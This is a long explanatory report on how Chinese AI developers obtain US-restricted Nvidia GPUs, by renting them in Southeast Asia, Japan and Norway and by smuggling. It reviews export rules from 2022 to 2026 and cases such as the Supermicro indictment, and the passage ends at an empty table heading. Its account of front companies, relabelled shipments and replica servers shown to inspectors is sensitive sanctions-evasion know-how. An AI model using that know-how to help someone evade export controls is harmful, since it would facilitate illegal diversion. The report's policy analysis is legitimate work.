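# Renting GPUs Abroad and Smuggling Them Home: How Chinese AI Developers Get Restricted Chips

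## What do US chip controls restrict, and which routes do they leave?

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and the California company Nvidia designs most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Chinese AI developers have still gained access to restricted GPUs, mainly by renting computing power in data centers abroad, which was largely legal until November 2026, and by buying chips smuggled into China.

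### What the chips do

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and using it means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. A GPU does many of these operations at once. To train a model, a developer passes huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. The GPUs usually have to be close together and linked by fast connections, because they exchange results at almost every step.

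Running a finished model demands less of each machine than training it does. A single server, or a small group of them, can answer a user's question, and a company can spread its servers over many sites. The total computing power needed still grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each answer. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's o1 model gave better answers when it had more computing time to reason, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek had found ways to train and run its models efficiently, but it still named its limited access to GPUs as a significant impediment. Goujon and colleagues expect developers to use such efficiency gains to build larger models, so that demand for chips does not fall.

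A chip's location matters for engineering, since a big training run needs its chips in one place or in a few well-connected ones, but it matters even more for the law. US rules depend on where a chip goes and who receives it, so a GPU that nobody could lawfully ship to Shenzhen without a licence could be installed in Malaysia and do the same work for the same engineers.

### How regulators and researchers count chips

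US export rules grade a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak number of arithmetic operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest product counts. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs. Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second.

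The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025, would have let each country in its middle tier import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million over three years. Dividing that cap by 15,800, the TPP of one H100, gives 50,000 H100s. Goujon and colleagues also put the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s.

Both measures cover arithmetic but not memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, but it moves data in and out of memory faster than an H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer users, so measuring a stock of H20s in H100e understates its capacity for that work.

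### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required licences to export advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, and also covered equipment for making such chips. When BIS revised the rule a year later, it argued that models trained on these chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's H100, but the company kept selling to China by offering the H800, a version with slower connections between chips.

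The October 2023 revision, in force from 17 November, changed the performance test so that it also covered the H800. It also added a test of corporate nationality, requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which comprises countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS applied a presumption of denial to those buyers, meaning that it would normally refuse a licence. The revision also extended licence requirements to some other countries, but BIS presumed approval there unless the buyer was Chinese or from another D:5 country.

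Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 thresholds and sold it in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one. The administration agreed that summer to grant licences.

By then the Biden administration had issued the far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions by country. Eighteen close partners would have kept nearly free access, and China and other embargoed countries would have stayed under an effective ban. All other countries would have faced the cap of 790 million TPP, with exceptions for cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power) vetted by the US government. American providers would have had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the US and could have put no more than 7% of it in any one capped country. The rule would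 therefore have limited the number of GPUs in places such as Malaysia, where Chinese customers could rent them.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced controls on chip rental.

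The next change loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but more and faster memory. In January, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits at about 20,900 TPP, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is well over the TPP limit at about 36,000.

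A licence under this rule carries several conditions:

- The aggregate TPP of a product going to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped of that product to customers in the United States for use there. Since the comparison is within one product, this means one chip for China for every two at home. The count of US sales starts at the product's launch, so a chip that has sold well for years brings a large allowance with it.
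- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer may not be a military or intelligence user, or a company on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence.
- If the buyer rents the chips out, it must screen its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there. Nobody may pass on weights trained on the chips to an end user missing from the licence application unless BIS agrees.

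By January 2026 BIS was already regulating remote use, but only as a condition of a licence. A Malaysian company that needed no licence for its GPUs did not have to hand over a list of remote users. Oddly, the rule also let BIS consider an H200 for a Chinese company's data center in Shenzhen case by case, while an H200 for the same company's subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

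### Why a rule on exports did not reach rental

Export controls apply when chips, software or technical information move. A customer can rent GPUs without receiving any controlled item. A cloud provider in a third country can lawfully buy GPUs if it is not Chinese and the sale to that country does not require a licence. Once the provider has installed them, a developer in Beijing can open an account, upload its code and data, run the job on the GPUs abroad, and download the result, which may be trained weights or a model's answers.

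Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the service of providing computing capacity is not subject to US export regulations. It was replying to a company that had asked in 2008 about customers who stored data or ran programs on other people's computers. The agency reaffirmed that opinion in Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), a letter about software that customers use online without downloading it. The reasoning, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) summarized it, is that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Another law firm, Wiley, concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that until November 2026 US controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

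Remote rentals were generally allowed, but BIS warned in May 2025 that a seller or provider could need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule also came with "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely, so "largely legal" is a safer description of the earlier rentals than "legal".

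### Six sources of computing power

A Chinese developer can look for computing power in six places. The table shows how US law treated each one just before the November 2026 rule took effect.

| Source | Where the chips are | Who holds them | US legal status before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal import | China | The developer or a Chinese cloud provider | Licence required; case-by-case review for the H200 class, presumption of denial above it |
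| Chinese-made chips | China | The same | No US export licence to buy them in China, but BIS warned that using some of them could breach US rules |
| Smuggled chips | China | The same | Illegal |
| Offshore ownership | A third country | A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence required since November 2023, presumption of denial |
| Rental in third countries | A third country | A cloud provider that is not Chinese | Generally no licence for the rental |
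| Rental in the United States | The United States | A cloud provider | Generally no licence for the rental |

Legal imports have depended on Beijing as much as on Washington. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms by May, but that shipments, once they began, were "very few". In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that China was issuing its own import licences case by case. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and most of those had to stay outside the mainland. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them to China and gave no reason, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips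 to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even at $20,000 apiece, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales to China. In both cases, far fewer chips from this channel were in use on the mainland than the US licences allowed.

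Most Chinese-made AI chips belong to Huawei's Ascend line, which SMIC manufactures. The US cannot license sales between Chinese companies, so it restricts their access to manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Goujon and colleagues found that as of February 2025, SMIC was still making advanced chips with older lithography machines, and press reports put the usable share of Ascend chips at 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. The researchers judged imported memory to be the greater constraint. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of US rules, which would make using them risky.

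Smuggled chips are GPUs that have ended up in China after someone diverted them, meaning moved them from their declared buyer or place of use to an unauthorised one. The developer gets the hardware itself, as it would with a legal import.

For the three sources outside China, legality depended on who bought the chips and where. If a local company bought one row of servers in Malaysia and a subsidiary of a Chinese group bought an identical row, the two could have a different legal status, even if the same engineers in Beijing used both. A cloud provider that concealed its Chinese parent would therefore need a licence to acquire the chips, however ordinary its rental business looked. The headquarters test applied only to destinations abroad, so it did not cover even chips that a Chinese group owned in the United States.

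### Subsidiaries abroad and the guidance of May 2026

Offshore ownership means that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company buys chips and keeps them outside China. The licence requirement for such purchases dates from November 2023, but for about a year many in the industry were unsure whether it still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most advanced chips to another section of the regulations, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could take that to cover everything in that section, including the older requirement on Chinese subsidiaries.

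In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion by deciding that the announcement was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected the decision to have little practical effect, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

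*The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have used the gap to buy high-end processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, without licences. An anonymous paper containing the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had been circulating in Washington. A single unnamed source in the chip supply chain put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed the company of the requirement by letter. If so, large direct sales by Nvidia through the gap are less likely, but the letter would not by itself have notified the server makers and resellers that also handle Nvidia's GPUs.

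The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS maintained that the requirement had never lapsed. Sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company outside the United States with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only other buyers. On this reading, unlicensed sales to Chinese subsidiaries during that year were violations unless an exception applied.

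However, the agency said that "bona fide operators" of data centers who were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. It did not define "bona fide operators", as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, saw another gap in the guidance. Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to make extra checks that the advanced chips they produced were not for Chinese shell companies.

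## How do Chinese firms rent GPUs in other countries?

Two *Wall Street Journal* investigations from 2025 together cover most of the process by which Chinese firms rent GPUs abroad, from the purchase of the chips to the return of the finished model. One traced servers from California to a data center in Jakarta, and the other followed engineers who carried training data from Beijing to Malaysia. Press accounts seldom follow a single rental through the whole process.

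### Buying and reserving the servers

In the Jakarta case, Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds servers. Aivres then sold 32 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Indosat got 2,304 GPUs at about $43,000 each, including the share of the server. Indosat bought the racks after finding a customer for them, according to PC Gamer's summary of the investigation. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, Tom's Hardware reported. However, a third of Aivres's parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

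Indosat paid for the hardware, so it carried the risk that the GPUs would lose their value before the rent had covered their cost. It reduced that risk by signing the customer first, and other operators reduce it with long contracts. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. These customers risk paying for GPUs that are out of date well before the contract ends. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and has since introduced two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

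Smaller operators have to borrow. Datasection, a Tokyo company that until recently sold data analytics and marketing services, agreed in May 2026 to pay $325 million for servers containing 5,080 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Its revenue in the previous financial year was about $217 million. According to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026), the company was negotiating with an investment firm for between $500 million and $1 billion, but had no guarantee of getting it. Nearly all of its AI revenue came from one customer, so in practice its ability to repay a lender would depend on that customer.

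Some customers pay part of the rent in advance. Under a deal that the *Financial Times* reported in October 2026, the Chinese internet company Tencent would pay the American cloud provider Oracle about $2.1 billion at the start of a five-year, $7 billion contract. Patrizio (2026) points out in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* that the advance payment would help Oracle pay for the data centers. It would also leave Tencent with more to lose if Oracle delivered late or US law changed during the contract.

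Private investors have also helped pay for servers. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that signed customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. A director of a Malaysian family office invested $5 million after the fund's managers told him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

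### Getting the data out and the model back

The Malaysian case comes from the same article. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Their employer, which Huang and Lin do not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. At eight GPUs per server, a common number, that would be about 2,400 GPUs.

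The company flew the data because it expected an internet transfer to take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but only about a week at 1 gigabit per second. A customer with a fast connection can therefore send its data over the internet, and one that keeps a cluster abroad for years needs to send most of its data only once.

Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be difficult once the hard drives had left the country. The developer paid for this work and would also have paid for a failed run, since the operator rents out machines and does not promise a good model. Distance matters little during the run itself, because the engineers only send instructions and check on progress.

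The four engineers later went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. This was about 1% or less of the data they had brought. A finished model can return to China over a fairly ordinary connection, since sending 400 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about nine hours. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), but the chips had never left the country.

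### Customers behind other companies

The same developer had first used the Malaysian data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Later that year, Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the users of their chips more strictly. The data center then asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both expected to attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

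Renting generally needed no licence, so the disguise did little to change the rental's legal position. It presumably helped more with suppliers, who might have stopped selling to the data center if they had known the customer was Chinese. Large companies use similar structures. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, uses GPUs in Malaysia that belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under US investigation over possible chip diversion. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, documents that Bloomberg reviewed show that the two deal through a Singaporean shell company, which is controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. Neither Alibaba nor Megaspeed commented.

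These layers make rentals hard to count. An operator's accounts may show one very large customer with an unfamiliar name, and an outsider then has to find out who owns it.

### Tencent

Datasection's accounts for the year to March 2026, for example, list ¥30.5 billion from NauNau Japan, a Tokyo intermediary, on behalf of an end customer that Datasection describes only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. The *Financial Times* identified the customer as Tencent, citing people familiar with the matter. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, responded, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", as quoted in Asianet News' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

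Tan describes the arrangement as a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200s. The newspaper, as reproduced by Wccftech, said only that contracts worth more than $1.2 billion gave the customer "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell GPUs. Some of this capacity was certainly running, since w.media reports that the AI business brought in about ¥4.5 billion (roughly $29 million) a month from October 2025. Spread over 15,000 GPUs, this comes to about $2.65 per GPU per hour, which is plausible but rather low for a Blackwell chip. The revenue therefore suggests a working cluster of 15,000 GPUs or somewhat fewer, but it doesn't confirm that Tencent was using them.

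Datasection's later figures are harder to interpret. In May 2026 it said it had 20,180 GPUs in operation across Japan, Australia and Thailand. But its new Japanese project and its first Australian data center were not due to start until July, and the Thai cluster was still "highly probable". Those three projects would have about 20,000 GPUs in total, suspiciously close to the number it reported as already running. Another four projects, totaling 270,000 GPUs, were only prospects.

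Tencent's reported contract with Oracle is much larger, at roughly 100,000 AI chips in several Southeast Asian data centers. The *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the deal, according to the Thai news site RYT9. Neither company has confirmed it or disclosed which chips it covers, and Oracle offers AMD's as well as Nvidia's. The reported price is $7 billion over five years, or about $1.60 per chip per hour. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, puts that at 43% below the standard rate for an H100. Tencent may have got a large discount by paying early and buying in bulk. If it didn't, many of the chips are probably older or weaker than Blackwells. Without knowing which chips the deal covers, outsiders can't convert the 100,000 into H100e with much confidence.

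Tencent's published results are consistent with the reported Oracle deal but don't confirm it. Its capital spending rose 176% year on year to 53 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of advance payments for computing and data centers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). Dina's *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (2026) notes that AI spending had turned the company's cash flow negative. Tencent executives have said that new capacity will go first to training larger models and then to running them, and that any surplus may be offered to Tencent's cloud customers.

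On 1 December 2026, the *Financial Times*, again citing unnamed sources, reported a third arrangement, in which Tencent was to get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British neocloud (a newer cloud provider that specialises in GPUs). AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) adds that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was also a customer of Nscale.

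### ByteDance

ByteDance's rental of GPUs from Nscale in Norway is better documented than most because it appears in a company filing. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that a Singaporean ByteDance subsidiary called Spring rented more than 2,000 GPUs there and supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a planned US share sale did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

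The plans in Malaysia are much bigger. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to install about 500 racks with 36,000 B200 GPUs. These would equal about 82,000 H100e and would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance planned to use them for research outside China and to serve customers around the world. Aolani told the *Journal* that it was operating roughly $100 million of hardware, about 4% of the planned amount, so nearly all of this capacity still had to be built.

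Tom's Hardware found it unclear who would pay for the rest. If ByteDance was the real buyer, that could matter legally as well as commercially. Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and Nvidia considered ByteDance's use of it legal as long as the builders followed US export rules. Aivres, which had sold Indosat its racks, was again the supplier. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

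ByteDance's capacity from Oracle is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and may be larger still. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese firms can use about a million H100e of computing power remotely, and it treats this cluster as the biggest variable in that estimate. ChinaTalk had to assume a range for the number of GPUs in Johor, whereas the number in INF Tech's cluster is known. According to *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*, *The Wall Street Journal* also reported that ByteDance was among the companies spending billions of dollars on data centers in Johor. Such spending covers buildings, power and ordinary cloud computing as well as GPUs, so it is a poor guide to how many chips are there.

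### Alibaba and less documented users

Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models, Qwen and Doubao, partly in Southeast Asia, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that relied on people with direct knowledge. The companies lease the clusters from non-Chinese operators. According to TechSpot's account of the report, training moved steadily abroad after April 2025, when Washington restricted Nvidia's H20. One Singapore data center executive called renting there "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware. The accounts do not include the number of GPUs either company rents.

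Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) identifies the rented chips as H20s, while TechSpot names the more powerful A100 and H100 families. TechSpot is more likely to be right, since operators in Singapore could buy better chips than the H20.

DeepSeek was an exception because it had collected enough Nvidia GPUs before the latest restrictions to keep training in China. It was also working with Huawei's engineers to prepare for future training runs. Other Chinese companies were increasingly using domestic chips to run their finished models, even those they had trained on rented Nvidia GPUs.

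There is less evidence about other users. According to Tan, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, but Tan does not say how many of them got it. Early in 2025, a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data center had intended for an American cloud company. In summer 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The remote use, if it happened, would not by itself have been an offence at the time.

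### How much was contracted and how much was running

The table lists the arrangements for which there is a number of chips or servers.

| Customer and provider | Place | Chips | State when reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, unnamed data center | Malaysia | About 300 servers | In use, March 2025 | Press interviews and a company registry document |
| INF Tech, Indosat | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | In use | *Wall Street Journal* investigation |
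| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Earning revenue in 2025 | Company filing |
| Tencent, Datasection | Japan and possibly elsewhere | A large part of 15,000 Blackwells | At least partly in use | Unnamed sources for the customer; company accounts for the revenue |
| ByteDance, Aolani | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Mostly still to be built | Unnamed sources; Aolani confirmed its existing hardware |
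| ByteDance, possible cluster | Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s | Under consideration | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent, Oracle | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | Contract reportedly signed | Two unnamed sources |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Access still to come | Unnamed sources |

At eight GPUs per server, the first four rows add up to at most about 22,000 GPUs. The last four add up to about 149,000, more than six times as many, so no Chinese engineer was yet known to have used most of the GPUs in the table. The real gap may be smaller, because the table leaves out Oracle's cluster in Johor and Alibaba's rentals, which were already in use but have no published count.

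The evidence is also weaker for the larger figures. A filing or a registry document supports two of the smaller cases, but the reports of both of Tencent's contracts from late 2026 rely on unnamed sources in the *Financial Times*. Companies had commercial reasons to keep quiet about even legal rentals, so a lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against a deal.

### Rental inside the United States

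Tan thinks some Chinese companies probably rent GPUs in the United States too, but has much less information about this than about Southeast Asia. None of the documented cases involves a US-based cluster comparable to INF Tech's or Datasection's.

One likely reason is that these rentals leave fewer traces. When an Indonesian telecoms company buys 32 racks for one customer, reporters can follow the sale, the shipment and the new cluster. An American provider can sell time on GPUs it already owns, alongside thousands of other accounts. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required cloud providers to check who their foreign customers were, but it never took effect.

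Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States. But American law also lets it collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so companies concerned mainly about surveillance would have reason to avoid those providers everywhere. Yet the largest contract in the table is with Oracle, an American company. Price, available capacity and the wish to serve customers in Asia may matter just as much.

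### Negotiations and reservations in 2026

Early in 2026, Chinese developers began negotiating to rent Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, in data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. Nvidia had only just presented the chips, so these talks don't count as rented capacity.

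The developers already knew the drawbacks of renting. Insiders told the *Journal* that rented Blackwells had been expensive and awkward to work with. Renters have less freedom to adapt the system, may have to wait for access, and depend on the operator to build on time. Chinese firms' budgets were also limited. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that China's largest cloud companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American counterparts spent.

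Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story of 12 November that cited three unnamed people. According to the story, one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure capacity abroad, other companies had asked data center operators about reservations, and smaller AI labs were considering reserving capacity in Southeast Asia. Their main worry was that Congress would pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring rented computing power under export controls. The Commerce Department acted first, with a licence requirement that took effect a week after the Reuters story. By early December the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

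## How are GPUs diverted into China?

GPU smuggling usually begins with an ordinary-looking sale to a company that may lawfully buy the chips. The chips then go to someone in China. Public knowledge of this comes mainly from criminal cases, most of them American, and from reporters who interviewed chip sellers in China.

### From Nvidia to the data center

Nvidia designs its GPUs but has no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the silicon and joins it to high-bandwidth memory in a single package. Contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards, commonly eight to a board. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell add processors, networking, power and cooling, then sell the finished machines.

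The largest cloud companies buy servers in bulk from the makers. Smaller customers often buy from a distributor, which supplies many other businesses, or from a reseller, usually a smaller local firm that may also install the equipment. A GPU in a mid-sized data center may therefore have had several owners. Each probably knew its own customer much better than the businesses that customer sold to.

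In the cases described below, GPUs left this chain as finished products, not at TSMC's factories. Some left through small American resellers. Others allegedly left through a Southeast Asian company that ordered servers with help from insiders at the server maker. GPUs may also disappear after delivery to a real data center operator, as is suspected in the case of Megaspeed, Alibaba's supplier in Malaysia.

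Some A100s and H100s are separate cards that fit in hand luggage. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a college student who dealt in just six A100s. Nvidia sells the newer B200 mainly on eight-GPU boards or in whole racks, so B200s normally move as freight, with shipping papers that name a recipient. Anyone diverting them in quantity therefore needs a company to name as the recipient.

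### Buying on behalf of a hidden customer

The company that orders the servers is usually a front. It buys them in its own name and tells the seller that it or another permitted firm will use them. The servers then go on to China with false documents about the goods or the recipient. Brokers often connect the front with the Chinese customer, and according to Epoch AI, middlemen were involved in every diversion case known by April 2026.

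The front company's location determines when somebody breaks the law. An American company can buy GPUs in the United States without an export licence, so the offence occurs when the chips leave the country. A non-Chinese company in Malaysia or Thailand could also generally import them without a licence, and the offence was sending them on to China. If the American exporter knew that the chips would go to China, the shipment to Malaysia or Thailand was illegal too.

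Officials who looked only at the first shipment could easily find nothing wrong. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes shipments in a Los Angeles case that were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Their paperwork appeared valid because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would require licences for exports to both countries and three others, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

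Chips may also pass through Chinese-owned companies in the United States, which the headquarters test did not cover. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found some of these companies had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. That isn't smuggling if the chips stay with a permitted user, but each resale makes it harder for Nvidia or a server maker to know who has them.

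### The Supermicro insider case

The largest prosecution concerns people who worked for or with Supermicro, a California server maker. US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in March 2026 against three men:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, who was also a board member and a senior vice president.
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its office in Taiwan.
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

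The indictment charged each of them with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export control statute, an offense that carries up to 20 years in prison. It also charged them with conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States, which each carry up to five years. Supermicro is not a defendant, and the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to it only as "the U.S. Manufacturer".

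Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly falsified records so that Supermicro would approve the orders, and later showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas in place of the missing servers.

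Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment gives a specific value only for those shipped to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of the total. It also alleges, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most of the servers" went to China. If so, the diverted servers were worth more than $1.25 billion. Prosecutors have not yet proved these amounts at trial.

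Two export controls may explain the timing of the $510 million. The H20 restriction had just given Chinese buyers a new reason to want smuggled chips, and the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline gave anyone sending them through Southeast Asia a reason to hurry.

The indictment covers servers with H100, H200 and B200 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 GPUs, or about 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), assuming that half were B200s. In the same proportions, the $510 million of servers that left in about three weeks would have contained about 16,000 GPUs, or 29,000 H100e. That is several times the number of GPUs in INF Tech's rented cluster in Jakarta.

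Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the four counts are the three conspiracies in the original indictment and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. EconoTimes reports that the plea agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, which could make Sun an important witness against Liaw.

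Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Supermicro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's guilty plea does not establish whether Liaw is guilty or how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

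### Other American prosecutions

The table compares this case with other US prosecutions of people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China.

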